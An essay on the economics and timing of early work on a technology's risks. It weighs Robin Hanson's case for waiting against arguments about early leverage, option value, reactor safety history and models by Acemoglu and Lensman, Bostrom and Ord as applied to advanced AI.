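# When to work on a technology's risks before they appear: early leverage, early choice points and the case of AI

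## Why waiting is the usual rule

Early work on a technology's risks is study, institution-building or policy done before the systems that would cause those risks exist. Most technologies have had little of it. Engineers, insurers, courts and regulators have usually dealt with a danger after seeing some examples of it, and few people have found this scandalous. Economists and philosophers have asked whether waiting is sensible and when it fails. In recent years their debate has mostly been about artificial intelligence, where some researchers began working in the 2000s on dangers from systems that nobody had built.

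Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, defended waiting as the default in September 2019, when Asya Bergal and Robert Long interviewed him for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. They asked whether it was valuable to put significant effort into reducing the risk from advanced AI, and he replied that "probably now isn't the right time" (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*). He expected AI to be a big fraction of the world when it arrived, and to deserve a fair bit of effort at some point. But for most things, he said, people should wait until the thing has shown itself "in a substantial form" before they envision its problems and deal with them.

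Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability or impact. They are best given as probabilities spread over many years, because a single date doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another disaster that would permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. People in the field call their estimate of the chance of such a disaster "P(doom)". Duncan Weldon writes in Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) that the phrase reached a wide public in September 2026, after current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic wrote that they thought the danger was real. Weldon adds that cynics saw a motive for AI companies to talk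 up the power of their product before selling shares.

### What waiting buys

Hanson gave two reasons to wait: people will know more later, and they will have more to spend.

He pointed out that nobody in 2019 could say how advanced AI would be structured, how it would fit into the economy, or on what terms people would buy it and deal with it. He made the point more strongly in a 2022 essay, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, writing that knowing how systems do concrete tasks "has usually been the key to controlling past systems". His example is a taxi firm that hires an AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stops sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm notices quickly and replaces it. Someone trying to prevent that failure thirty years earlier would have had to guess what the scheduler was, what it controlled and who was watching it.

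The financial argument for waiting is that invested money compounds. In a March 2023 post, *AI risk again*, Hanson puts the doubling time of the world economy at about fifteen years, so a fund that only kept pace with the economy would be four times as large after thirty years. Anyone who spends a dollar today on a danger thirty years off has to believe that it will do as much good as four dollars spent then by people who understand the danger better. Some of that gain is illusory, because research money mostly pays for researchers' time, and salaries rise as the economy grows. The gain also depends heavily on the length of the wait. Over three years the same fund grows by about 15 percent, which is a weak reason to delay.

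Hanson allowed exceptions to these reasons for waiting when there is "an especially early leverage, or an especially early choice point". Early leverage means that a unit of effort reduces the risk more if people use it now than if they save it. An early choice point is a decision that shapes the later risk and closes, or becomes very hard to change, before anyone can see the risk. Leverage is a matter of degree, and one can in principle weigh it against the growth of savings, but once a choice point has passed, a larger budget may achieve nothing. The case Hanson had heard most about was foom, a sudden local explosion in the capability of one team's AI, which would leave no time to act once it had begun. He accepted that this scenario would justify early work but thought the scenario improbable.

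### Car crashes and reactors

Hanson uses the car crash as his model of a problem that is safe to leave until it appears. Each crash happens in one place and kills few people, and crashes are frequent. So people can wait for real ones, examine the wreckage and change the road, the car or the law.

The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, about a hundred a day (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). Its follow-up, *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026), gives a rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, down from 1.19 the year before. With this many events, a statistician can detect a change of a few percent within a year and compare one kind of road or driver with another. This evidence is far more useful than any theory of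 crashes made in advance would have been.

People die while society learns from accidents in this way, and society tolerates these deaths because no single accident threatens its survival. The features Hanson names therefore matter for different reasons. Frequent accidents provide evidence, and when accidents are also small and local, people survive to use it. A danger could have one of these features without the others. If accidents were rare and hurt only a few people, society would learn slowly but suffer no great damage in the meantime. If the first accident were enormous, society might learn a great deal from it, but too late.

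Hanson acknowledged that people sometimes anticipate accidents they have never seen, and he cited the best-known example, the design of large nuclear plants. Before building one, engineers consider everything that could go wrong, singly and in pairs, work out what would follow, and change the design accordingly. Hanson's point was that they need a design to do this, because they can't ask what happens if a particular pipe bursts until the design includes that pipe.

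The history of reactor safety mostly supports his view. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked a team led by Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risks of commercial reactors. About fifty plants were running, and none had released a significant amount of radioactivity in an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later took over the work and published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). In its summary, the team wrote that the risks "had to be estimated, rather than measured". The team could quote a count of deaths from motor accidents, 55,791 in a year, but estimating the reactor risks took sixty people three years and about four million dollars.

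Their main tool was the fault tree. An engineer starts from the disaster, such as a melted core, and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. One route to a melted core requires both a loss of cooling water and a failure of the emergency cooling system. Suppose, for illustration, that the first has a one in a thousand chance of happening in a given year, and the second happens one time in a hundred when the system is needed. The chance of both in a given year would then be one in a hundred thousand. This multiplication is valid if the two failures are independent. If a single operator mistake can cause both, the true chance is higher, perhaps much higher.

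Thomas Wellock, the commission's historian, describes the study's reception in NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*. Critics attacked the probabilities, and an outside committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". The commission accepted the criticism and disavowed the summary. Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor. Rasmussen's team had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both occurred there. The analysts had thus identified rather well how a reactor might fail before any had failed so badly, but their estimates of how often it would happen were rather poor.

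A flat rule of waiting for the accident would have forbidden this foresight, but it was foresight about machines that existed, and US law now ties risk assessment to a specific design. eCFR's *Contents of applications; technical information* requires a company seeking certification of a reactor design to submit an "essentially complete" design, leaving out only site-specific parts such as the water intake, together with a risk assessment of that design. Even this most anticipatory branch of engineering also relies on past accidents, since the company must show how it has used lessons from operating experience and address a list of requirements that date from Three Mile Island.

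By the time a design is concrete, people have already made most of the choices, a drawback of waiting that Hanson did not dwell on. Fuller drawings allow a better failure analysis, but by then the findings are harder to act on. Rasmussen's team began when dozens of plants were already running, so they could recommend better valves and training, but hardly a different kind of reactor.

### The year 1000

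Bergal told Hanson she had heard several people argue that, even if AGI is far away, it makes sense to start building a research field now so that trained people and useful ideas are available when needed. Hanson answered with a thought experiment in which people in the year 1000 are asked to deal with major problems of the present, such as nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. He asked whether they should have founded a field of nuclear conflict studies. His 2023 post makes the same point with people in 1500 who are asked to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century.

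The gravity of a danger does not by itself give anyone early leverage over it. Nuclear war, unlike a car crash, is neither small nor local, and nobody would want to learn about it by frequent trial, so it was a strong candidate for early attention. Yet the scholars of the year 1000 could have done nothing useful about it, because they had no nuclear physics and no notion of the kind of arms treaty that might help. Hanson also separated severity from early leverage in the interview. He said that one newer argument about AI gave a reason to think the consequences might be especially bad, and hence to invest more, but not a reason to invest early.

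The example depends on the thousand years between the worker and the problem. The same request would not have sounded silly in 1939, a few months after the discovery of fission. Hanson himself made roughly this point when he argued that a field is worth building if the time it takes to build roughly matches the time until someone needs it, and that building is "crazy" if the two differ by a factor of ten or a thousand. If a research field takes fifteen years to grow, his rule implies that people should do something else if AGI is 150 years away, but that they are already late if it is ten years away.

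In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away. Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, judged that these long timelines explained much of his disagreement with people who worked on AI risk, and Hanson's replies support that reading. When Bergal described research that assumed AGI would arrive within about twenty years and be built on something like current methods, Hanson doubted the assumption but said that, given it, he had no objection to the work.

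Fewer people now doubt that advanced AI could arrive soon. As late as October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy was saying that AI agents were not very capable and needed another decade of work. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, uses him to show how sharply opinion then turned. An editors' note to an earlier episode of the same podcast, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, records that after a sceptical 2025, many experts suddenly began in early 2026 to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress. Such swings are a reason to distrust any single forecast. They also make the year 1000 look like a poor analogy for the present. If the technology is close, only Hanson's point about knowledge still holds. People may still learn more in the next two years than in the last ten, and a plan drawn up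 today may still be designed for the wrong kind of system.

### Who should be working on it anyway

Waiting by default still leaves room for some people to think about the problem early. Hanson divided work on AI's dangers into two categories. The first is solving actual problems, which people can hardly begin until they have real systems that go wrong. He expected this to make up the overwhelming majority of all the work ever done on AI's dangers. He was happy for people to work on computer security or deepfakes in 2019, since those problems had arrived. The second is thinking in general terms about what kinds of thing might go wrong and what approaches might help.

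He told AI Impacts that the second sort of work should never stop ("It's not zero at any time"), because people need to know the subject fairly well to judge when the time for the first sort has come. He thought that 100 people would probably be enough and that even 10 might do. He also suggested that this might be the time to set up a system for tracking progress, so that people would know when to start building a field in earnest.

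These numbers are a guess, and Hanson offered no calculation for them. At another point he said that 100 academics might be justified partly because the subject pushed decision theory in interesting directions, which has little to do with safety. Rasmussen needed sixty people to analyse machines he could walk around in. But the number of researchers bothered Hanson less than the share of attention AI risk received. He complained that it had crowded out nearly every other topic among people willing to think seriously about the future.

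The AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied to the interview in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson’s AI Impacts interview*. Byrnes agrees entirely that there will be far more safety work to do once people know what they are building, though he would say "even more" because he thinks there is already plenty. He also denies that a small group can just keep watch, because in his view today's choices about what kind of AI to research will determine what kind of AGI arrives, and some kinds will be harder to make safe. This is the right sort of reply because Byrnes accepts the terms of Hanson's rule and says that AI falls under one of its exceptions, the one for early choice points.

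### Waiting to study a risk and delaying the technology

"Waiting" can mean delaying the study of a danger while the technology goes ahead, or delaying the technology itself, and people on both sides switch between the two meanings. Hanson favours the first and opposes the second. In *AI risk again*, written while many people were alarmed by ChatGPT, he argues that fear of nuclear accidents led to regulation that has kept nuclear power from most of its potential for seventy years, and he expects that an attempt to slow AI could end up stopping it.

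*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) includes several measures under slowing a technology, such as reducing the general speed of progress, shifting effort from riskier lines of research to others, and halting some kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. Grace thinks such measures deserve far more consideration than they had received. One objection she had heard starts from Hanson's premise that safety work goes best just before the dangerous system exists. If so, perhaps developers should get as close to that system as they can, stop, and do the safety work there. Someone who favours waiting by default could therefore support a late pause.

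Studying a technology's risks early takes up the time of the people who do it, while delaying the technology affects everyone who would have used it, including people it would have cured or made richer. If people learn about the risks mainly by working with real systems, delaying those systems also delays that knowledge. An argument for early study therefore doesn't by itself justify delay, and the case for early study is no weaker if delay is a bad idea.

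### The burden of proof

Under Hanson's rule, anyone who wants to start work early must argue that the case is an exception to waiting. The reason is that the future holds a great many possible problems, most of which will never arrive or will arrive in a form that nobody pictured. Any of them might be serious, so if that were enough to justify early work, there would be too many problems to work on.

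Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, by contrast urges people to try to understand AI's effects now, so that they don't discover its potential for harm "only after it is too late to avert". He particularly fears that AI will concentrate power in large organisations run by few people, and so weaken political institutions. By Hanson's standard, this risk could justify an exception to waiting, but we would need to know why the concentration would be hard to undo once it became visible, and what people could do today that would still help when it came.

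Hanson asked two questions about AI that apply to any proposal for early work: what fraction of the problems will be of the unusual kind, where waiting for a visible sign means waiting too long, and how far can anyone anticipate those problems now? Nuclear war was a problem of that kind, but nobody could have anticipated it in the year 1000. Hanson did not think anyone had adequately made the case for early work on AI. In his 2022 essay, he was puzzled that so many experts had given up the idea of a sudden explosion in AI capabilities but still treated the work as urgent. He asked why early efforts to design controls should be especially valuable if progress is going to be gradual.

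## What waiting is worth when a step cannot be undone

Economists took up the value of waiting in the 1970s, with land as their example. A planner can develop a wild valley now or leave it. If she leaves it, she can still develop it later, but if she develops it, she can't get the wilderness back. She doesn't know how much people will eventually value either use, but she expects to find out. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that she has a reason to wait that she would miss if she only compared average costs with average benefits. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and named it the irreversibility effect.

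Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until one knows more. Arrow and Fisher called their version quasi-option value because other economists were already using "option value" for a quantity that depended on people's dislike of risk. Their version applies even to a planner who cares only about average outcomes.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the formula. Let B(0) be the later benefit if the valley stays wild and B(1) the later benefit if someone develops it. Both are uncertain today, and E stands for an average weighted by probability. Then:

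Quasi-option value = E[max(B(0), B(1))] − max(E[B(0)], E[B(1)])

The first term is what the planner gets on average if she learns the benefits before picking the better use. The second is what she gets on average if she picks now, knowing only the average benefits. The difference is never negative, because a planner who learns first can ignore what she has learned.

Suppose that development will be worth either 30 more than wilderness or 20 less, with equal chances. On average it is worth 5 more, so a planner who had to choose today would build. If she can wait until she knows which case holds, she builds only in the good one and gains 15 on average. The difference of 10 is the quasi-option value, and she should wait unless having the development in the first period is worth more than that.

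Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck found the same quantity in business investment. In their example, which Fisher retells, a firm can build a widget factory now or wait a year to see whether the price of widgets rises or falls. Suppose the factory costs 1,000, earns 100 in its first year, and then earns either 150 or 50 a year forever, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the factory is worth 1,100 today, so building it now yields an expected profit of 100. A firm that waits will build only if earnings rise to 150, for a profit of 650. Because the chance of that is one half, the expected profit from waiting, discounted by one year, is about 295, nearly three times the profit from building now.

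Fisher shows that the two formulas are equivalent. Being able to postpone has value only if people learn in the meantime, and learning has value only if they can still change course. Arrow and Fisher also assumed independent learning, Hanemann's (1985) term in *Quasi-Option Value* for information that arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. This assumption roughly holds for someone who puts off studying AI's dangers, because other people go on building AI and the evidence keeps coming. It may not hold for someone who wants to put off AI itself, because the evidence may depend on AI being built.

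### Irreversible on both sides

Early work on a technology's risks resembles the widget factory, because researchers can't get back the years they spend on a danger that may not exist or may take a form they didn't expect. On that count, option value supports Hanson's rule of waiting. But option value also supports acting early, because the harm resembles the valley, and a society that waits too long may find that the disaster has already happened.

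Climate economists faced this difficulty in the 1990s. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, quote the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on the two risks. Countries that cut emissions fast will have scrapped power stations unnecessarily if warming proves mild, but countries that delay will have to cut even faster later, and scrap more, if it proves severe. Nor can a country recover the money it spent on pollution-control equipment if it learns that the pollution was harmless. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says more generally that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the benefits it protects, and gives fishing fleets as a standard example of capital with a single use.

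Even when a harm would be permanent, the case for a precaution also depends on how much the precaution costs and how likely it is to work. A wasted research programme is usually a far smaller loss than a catastrophe. That difference favours early work, but only to the extent that the programme would prevent the catastrophe.

### Does expecting to learn justify more caution now?

People often argue that if society expects to learn more later, it should be especially careful now. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, worked out when this is true. He compared two people who face the same uncertainty today but expect different amounts of information before their next decision, and asked which would act more cautiously now.

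In an all-or-nothing choice, committing is worth the same to someone who expects to learn a lot as to someone who expects to learn little, because information can't help once they have committed. Holding back is worth more to the person who will learn more. So if holding back is right for the person who expects to learn little, it is also right for the person who expects to learn a lot. Epstein found the same in a model where a planner chooses how much farmland to pave over for highways and can't turn the highways back into farms. The planner paves less when she expects to learn more.

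Epstein's general condition covers choices of degree. It uses a curve showing how much one more unit of action today adds to the best achievable result later, for each belief people might come to hold. Better information spreads those later beliefs out, leaving people more confident in one direction or the other. If the curve is concave (it bends downwards, like an arch), this spread lowers the average amount added, and people should do less of the action now. If it is convex, they should do more. If it is neither, the answer depends on the case. When he applied the test to a person deciding how much to save and a firm deciding how much capital to buy, whether they should do more or less depended on details of their preferences and technology.

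Gollier and colleagues studied a case closer to pollution, in which people enjoy a product now that may prove toxic as it accumulates. The prospect of better science affects how much they consume today in two opposite ways. They will be better off on average in future because they will adjust to what they learn, so they worry less and consume more today. But their future also becomes more variable because they will react strongly to extreme news, and a prudent person prepares for that by consuming less today.

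Which effect is larger depends on the utility function v, which turns consumption into well-being. Economists measure risk aversion by A = −v″/v′, and prudence, the strength of the motive to save against a riskier future, by P = −v‴/v″. In the cases where Gollier and colleagues found a definite answer, better information justifies more caution now only if P is larger than 2A. For one common family of utility functions, this means that relative risk aversion must be below 1, and its published estimates range from 0.1 to 100.

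In their simulation with the number at 0.5, moving from no information to fairly good information cuts the best consumption of the suspect product today from 10 units to 4. If people also can't remove the toxin faster than it decays, consumption drops below 2 units. With the number at 2 and without that constraint, better information makes people consume more.

Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found that even the simplest model of warming fails Epstein's tests. They then put learning into a more realistic climate model. For most settings, the best cuts in emissions now were smaller when better information was expected later. Irreversibility changes today's choice only if people might later want to go back further than they can. In a warming model, this would mean wanting to emit less than nothing, which Gollier and colleagues thought rather unlikely.

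Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defend the older view. They argue that the published tests are sufficient but not necessary, so a model can fail them and still show the irreversibility effect, and that the true exceptions are special and probably unimportant in practice. They are right about the tests, but Ulph and Ulph also calculated the best policy directly, so their result doesn't rest on the failed test alone.

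The theory's clearest result for new technologies concerns all-or-nothing choices. If releasing a technology would close off every alternative, the prospect of learning more is a reason not to release it yet. How much to spend on early research is a matter of degree, and the theory has no general answer for that.

### A worked example

Suppose a technology has a 0.2 chance of being dangerous, and the danger will cost 100 if nobody deals with it. Early work costs 10, and people have to pay for it before they know whether the danger is real. Late work costs 15 and succeeds with probability q, but people do it only if they find that the danger is real. All costs are in today's money, which already allows for the growth of savings.

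If early work always succeeds, acting early costs 10. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × (15 + 100 × (1 − q)), where q is the probability that late work succeeds, because the danger appears only one time in five. If late work always succeeds, the expected cost of waiting is 3, much less than that of acting early, even though late work itself costs 50% more than early work. If late work succeeds only half the time, the expected cost of waiting is 13 and acting early is better. The two options have the same expected cost at q = 0.65.

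In this example, the quasi-option value is how much people who have decided to wait gain by learning whether the danger is real. If late work always succeeds, people who don't learn pay 15 to be safe and people who do learn pay 3 on average, so the gain is 12. If late work succeeds half the time, people who don't learn do better to skip it and accept an expected loss of 20. People who do learn face an expected cost of 13, so the gain falls to 7, because knowing about the danger is less useful when late work may fail.

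The assumption that early work always succeeds is optimistic, because the people who do it can't yet see the problem clearly. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this nearsightedness. Suppose early work succeeds only half the time, and people can still try late work, with q = 0.5, if it fails. The expected loss from acting early is then the original 10, plus a 0.2 × 0.5 chance that the danger is real and early work fails, in which case the average further loss is 65. That makes 16.5 in total. The expected loss from waiting is still 13, so waiting is again the better choice.

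In general, early work is better if it costs less than its chance of success multiplied by the cost of waiting. The table applies this rule to early work that costs 10.

| Chance that late work succeeds | Expected cost of waiting | How often early work must succeed to be worth it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | Not worth it even if it always succeeds |
| 65% | 10 | Always, and then the two are equal |
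| 50% | 13 | More than 77% of the time |
| 25% | 18 | More than 56% of the time |
| 0% | 20 | More than 50% of the time |

In the last row, people skip late work altogether because it would be useless. Even then, early work isn't worth doing if it succeeds less than half the time. So neither advocates nor critics of early work can make their case just by showing that the other side's option will probably fail. They need to estimate the chances that early work and late repair will each succeed.

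These numbers also illustrate Hanson's distinction between a severe danger and one that calls for early effort. If the danger costs 1,000 instead of 100 and late work always succeeds, waiting still costs 3, because the harm never happens. If late work instead succeeds half the time, waiting costs 103, and early work is worth doing even if it succeeds only one time in ten. Severity is a reason to start early only when late work might fail, but then it is a strong reason and can justify early work that is unlikely to succeed.

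The example simplifies by treating early work as a single effort that either succeeds or fails, while in practice people can start with a little and add more. It also assumes that a failed early attempt doesn't change the odds of late repair, though it might raise them by leaving behind trained people, or lower them by leaving a bad rule that nobody can get rid of.

### Adopting a transformative technology slowly

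The example assumes that the technology arrives whatever anyone does. But society could also use the technology sparingly until people know more about it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modeled that choice with AI in mind.

The model economy has many sectors, and each can use an old, safe technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors can't switch back, a form of lock-in. A planner who cares only about average outcomes decides which sectors should switch to the new technology, and when.

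Each year without a disaster lowers the planner's estimate of the chance that one is coming. In the paper's illustration, that chance starts at 20 percent, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. By the paper's formula, the chance falls to about 8 percent after twenty quiet years and about 3 percent after forty. A sector should switch to the new technology when its gain from switching exceeds its expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on the chance that the disaster strikes soon, the chance that the sector can't switch back, and the damage it would then suffer.

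Adoption of the new technology should start slowly and speed up later. In the model, half the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it after a disaster, and damages would run from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, against 2 percent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60.

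Faster growth in a technology's capabilities can justify slower adoption, for two reasons. The damage from a disaster grows with those capabilities, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. A fast-growing technology also has most of its value far in the future, so a short delay loses little of the total. The second reason is especially strong in the 60-year case, where the planner discounts the future at 4 percent a year and the technology grows at 3.8 percent, so the two rates almost cancel. If damages are smaller than the technology's benefits, faster growth calls for faster adoption instead.

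Private firms in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this. If regulators can't set such taxes, they can still improve the outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

Much depends on the assumption that people learn about the technology at the same speed however widely they use it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they add that early use might speed up learning, in which case trying the technology in a few sectors could make sense. Years without harm are also less reassuring for AI than for a technology that stays the same, because twenty safe years with weak systems would be rather little evidence that much stronger ones are safe.

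The model includes no safety research. The planner can only hold back adoption and watch, so the results concern how fast to adopt the technology and don't show whether to study the danger early. However, slower adoption gives researchers more time, which may raise the chance that late work succeeds.

### The cost of delaying the technology

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, delay reduces output. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers the lives lost while waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might cure. Bostrom compares building such a system to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

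His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If a successful launch permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. In that case, launching increases expected years of life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 is a little over 40.

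Few people would take that bet, and the figure holds only if the choice is now or never. Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls each year as safety work advances, so people have to weigh a safer launch against the deaths that occur while they wait. With a starting risk of 50 percent, his formula gives a best delay of about nine years if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If it removes nine-tenths a year, the best delay is under two years, because most of the risk is soon gone. If it removes only a hundredth a year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting achieves too little. The delays get longer if people discount the distant future or value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth.

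A later version of the model divides the wait into the period before AGI exists and a pause between building it and releasing it widely. Bostrom assumes moderate safety progress in the first period, because researchers don't yet have the system they are worried about. Once they have it, he expects rapid progress for weeks or months, then slower gains. Under many settings the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The assumption that safety work speeds up once the system exists is Hanson's argument about knowledge in mathematical form. Because the model assumes this, its results aren't evidence for it. If some necessary safety work takes many years even with the system available to study, a short pause at the end won't be enough.

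When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, the best plan makes the launch date depend on the results. Developers launch soon if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. This is another example of option value. Bostrom notes that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now. Someone who also counts future generations would accept much longer delays for a small reduction in the risk of extinction, as he argued in 2003. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he lists ways in which a pause could backfire. One of these, which applies to early warnings in general, is that people who pause too soon and conclude that it was pointless will be less willing to pause when it would help.

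These costs of delay don't count against early study, since Bostrom's patient loses nothing if surgeons practise while she waits.

### Probabilities that nobody has

All these calculations start from numbers that nobody has measured. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20 percent by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts, and they say there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values that matter. A critic can reasonably ask what anyone learns from a recommendation of 40 or 60 years based on such a figure.

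One reply is that a decision rarely needs an exact probability, because it is often enough to know whether the probability is above or below a threshold. In the worked example, if late work succeeds half the time and early work always succeeds, early work is worth doing when the chance of danger is above about 15 percent. People whose estimates of that chance range from 20 to 60 percent can still agree on what to do. If early work succeeds only half the time, the threshold rises to about 31 percent, which is inside that range, so their disagreement matters again. The reply works when all the estimates are on the same side of the threshold, but for AI they often fall on both sides of any plausible threshold.

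Under the first set of assumptions, someone who waits without naming a probability is still acting as if the chance of danger were below 15 percent. Stating a probability at least lets other people dispute it.

Other economists accept that the odds are unknown and treat this as a further reason for care. Many people are ambiguity-averse, meaning they dislike a gamble with unknown odds more than a similar gamble with known ones. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, list this attitude beside the irreversibility effect and prudence as possible grounds for preventive measures before the science is settled. They also warn that interest groups can exploit missing evidence. Ambiguity aversion doesn't clearly favour early work, because the chance that early work will succeed is also unknown.

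We can use thresholds and ranges to compare acting with waiting, but not to set a timetable as precise as 60 years. They also show which guesses are most worth improving. We can't learn from past disasters how likely a wholly new technology is to be dangerous. But people have tried both early work and late repair on many older technologies, and those attempts give at least some evidence about how often each succeeds.

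## When work done early counts for more

An inequality makes Hanson's idea of early leverage exact. Let V(now) be the reduction in risk from one more unit of effort today, and V(later) the reduction from one more unit at some later date. Let G be the number of units that one saved unit becomes in the meantime. Early leverage exists when

V(now) > G × V(later)

For money, G is the growth of savings, which comes to 4 over thirty years at the rate Hanson used. Working time, unlike money, can't be stored, so a researcher who wants to save her effort has to turn it into something that lasts, such as money, skills or more researchers. G then depends on which she chooses.

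### Ord's advice in 2014

Toby Ord compared these choices in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group. He was writing for effective altruists, who try to find out where their money and working time will do the most good, and he asked which kinds of work against existential risk they should do first.

His reason for delay was nearsightedness. He imagined someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe. She may then learn that AI was not the greatest danger, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but she would have achieved more by waiting until she knew.

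However, Ord identified several kinds of work that gain from an early start. One is course setting, which means finding out whether a movement is heading in the right direction and redirecting it if it isn't. If a movement is training specialists in one danger when it should be training generalists, each year of delay leaves more people with the wrong training. Another is self-improvement, which covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as a degree, better management or political influence. A person gets more use out of a degree earned at 22 than one earned at 50. Ord also included any work that makes an organisation less likely to collapse.

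Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, mainly by recruiting. Ord thought an extra hour of early movement building could very well produce a hundred hours later. A return that large requires fast growth over many years. If a movement grows by 20 percent a year through its own recruiting, one hour becomes about 95 hours after twenty-five years, but only two and a half after five. Ord expected such growth to level off once a movement had reached the people easiest to interest. He also warned that rapid growth could change a movement's values or make it more likely to fall apart.

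Ord also counted investment as growth. An hour's wages invested in the stock market might buy two hours of labour two or three decades later. Hanson would call that waiting, so the two men disagree less than they seem to. Both would have kept most people away from detailed research on a distant danger. They differ over recruiting, which Ord wanted to begin decades in advance.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that early work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. Both figures are rough judgements, and he offered no data or calculation for them. He advised the movement to concentrate for about a decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and to leave most research on specific risks to the decades after that. He thought money, influence and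 supporters were especially safe to build up, because people can use them on whatever the problem turns out to be.

He did allow for some early technical research. It might show whether a risk was credible, win the subject academic respect, or give a movement something concrete to raise money for. In each case the point of the research is its effect on later work.

Ord's advice also depended on forecasts that are now old. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, and he assumed most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. If the risk is five years away, both of his large numbers should be smaller, because people can see the problem more clearly and a movement has less time to grow. The value of growth also depends on the direct work that follows it. A hundred extra hours are worth little if they come after the technology, or if nobody finds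 a useful way to use them.

### Does safety work need time or only resources?

Ord also gave serial depth as a reason to start early, though he said he was less certain of it than of the others. Builders can't start on a skyscraper's second storey until they have finished the first, and hiring more builders doesn't change that. Research may work the same way if each result depends on the one before.

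Suppose that making a technology safe takes 100 researcher-years, and that people must do 10 of them in sequence before they can share out the other 90. Ten researchers would need 19 years, a hundred about 11, and a thousand a little over 10. With only five years' warning, no budget would be large enough to finish in time, because the sequential work alone takes ten years.

Hanson doubts that AI safety is like this. He thinks solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it and hardly at all on how long they take. He accepts that some problems need a certain amount of time whatever the resources, but he doesn't think AI safety is one of them. He also expects work on actual systems to be far more useful than years of philosophy beforehand. If he is right, even rapid progress in AI would not be a reason to start early, provided there was enough warning to move people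 and money to the problem.

One reply draws on the history of science. Some fields have received a thousand times the resources they once had without producing discoveries a thousand times as fast. This could have several causes, with different implications for timing. If researchers make the easy discoveries first, each new result takes more resources whenever they do the work, and starting early gains little. If too few people have the necessary talent and motivation, or if large groups coordinate badly, a sudden increase in funding at the end will achieve much less than the same money spread over decades.

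General relativity is the usual example of a problem that more money could not have solved sooner. Fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein, and even fifty physicists of his ability would not have finished fifty times sooner. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, believes that alignment needs a lot of this kind of work. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* gives his description of it, in which a researcher has to "retreat to a mountain lair for a handful of years".

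But some breakthroughs need only one good idea, which any of several small teams might have. Public-key encryption was more like this than the moon landing was. If each team independently has a 5 percent chance of finding the idea within a few years, the chance that at least one of twenty teams finds it is 64 percent. On such problems, extra teams can make up for lost time, as Hanson would expect, but they don't help much if every team is missing the same piece of earlier work.

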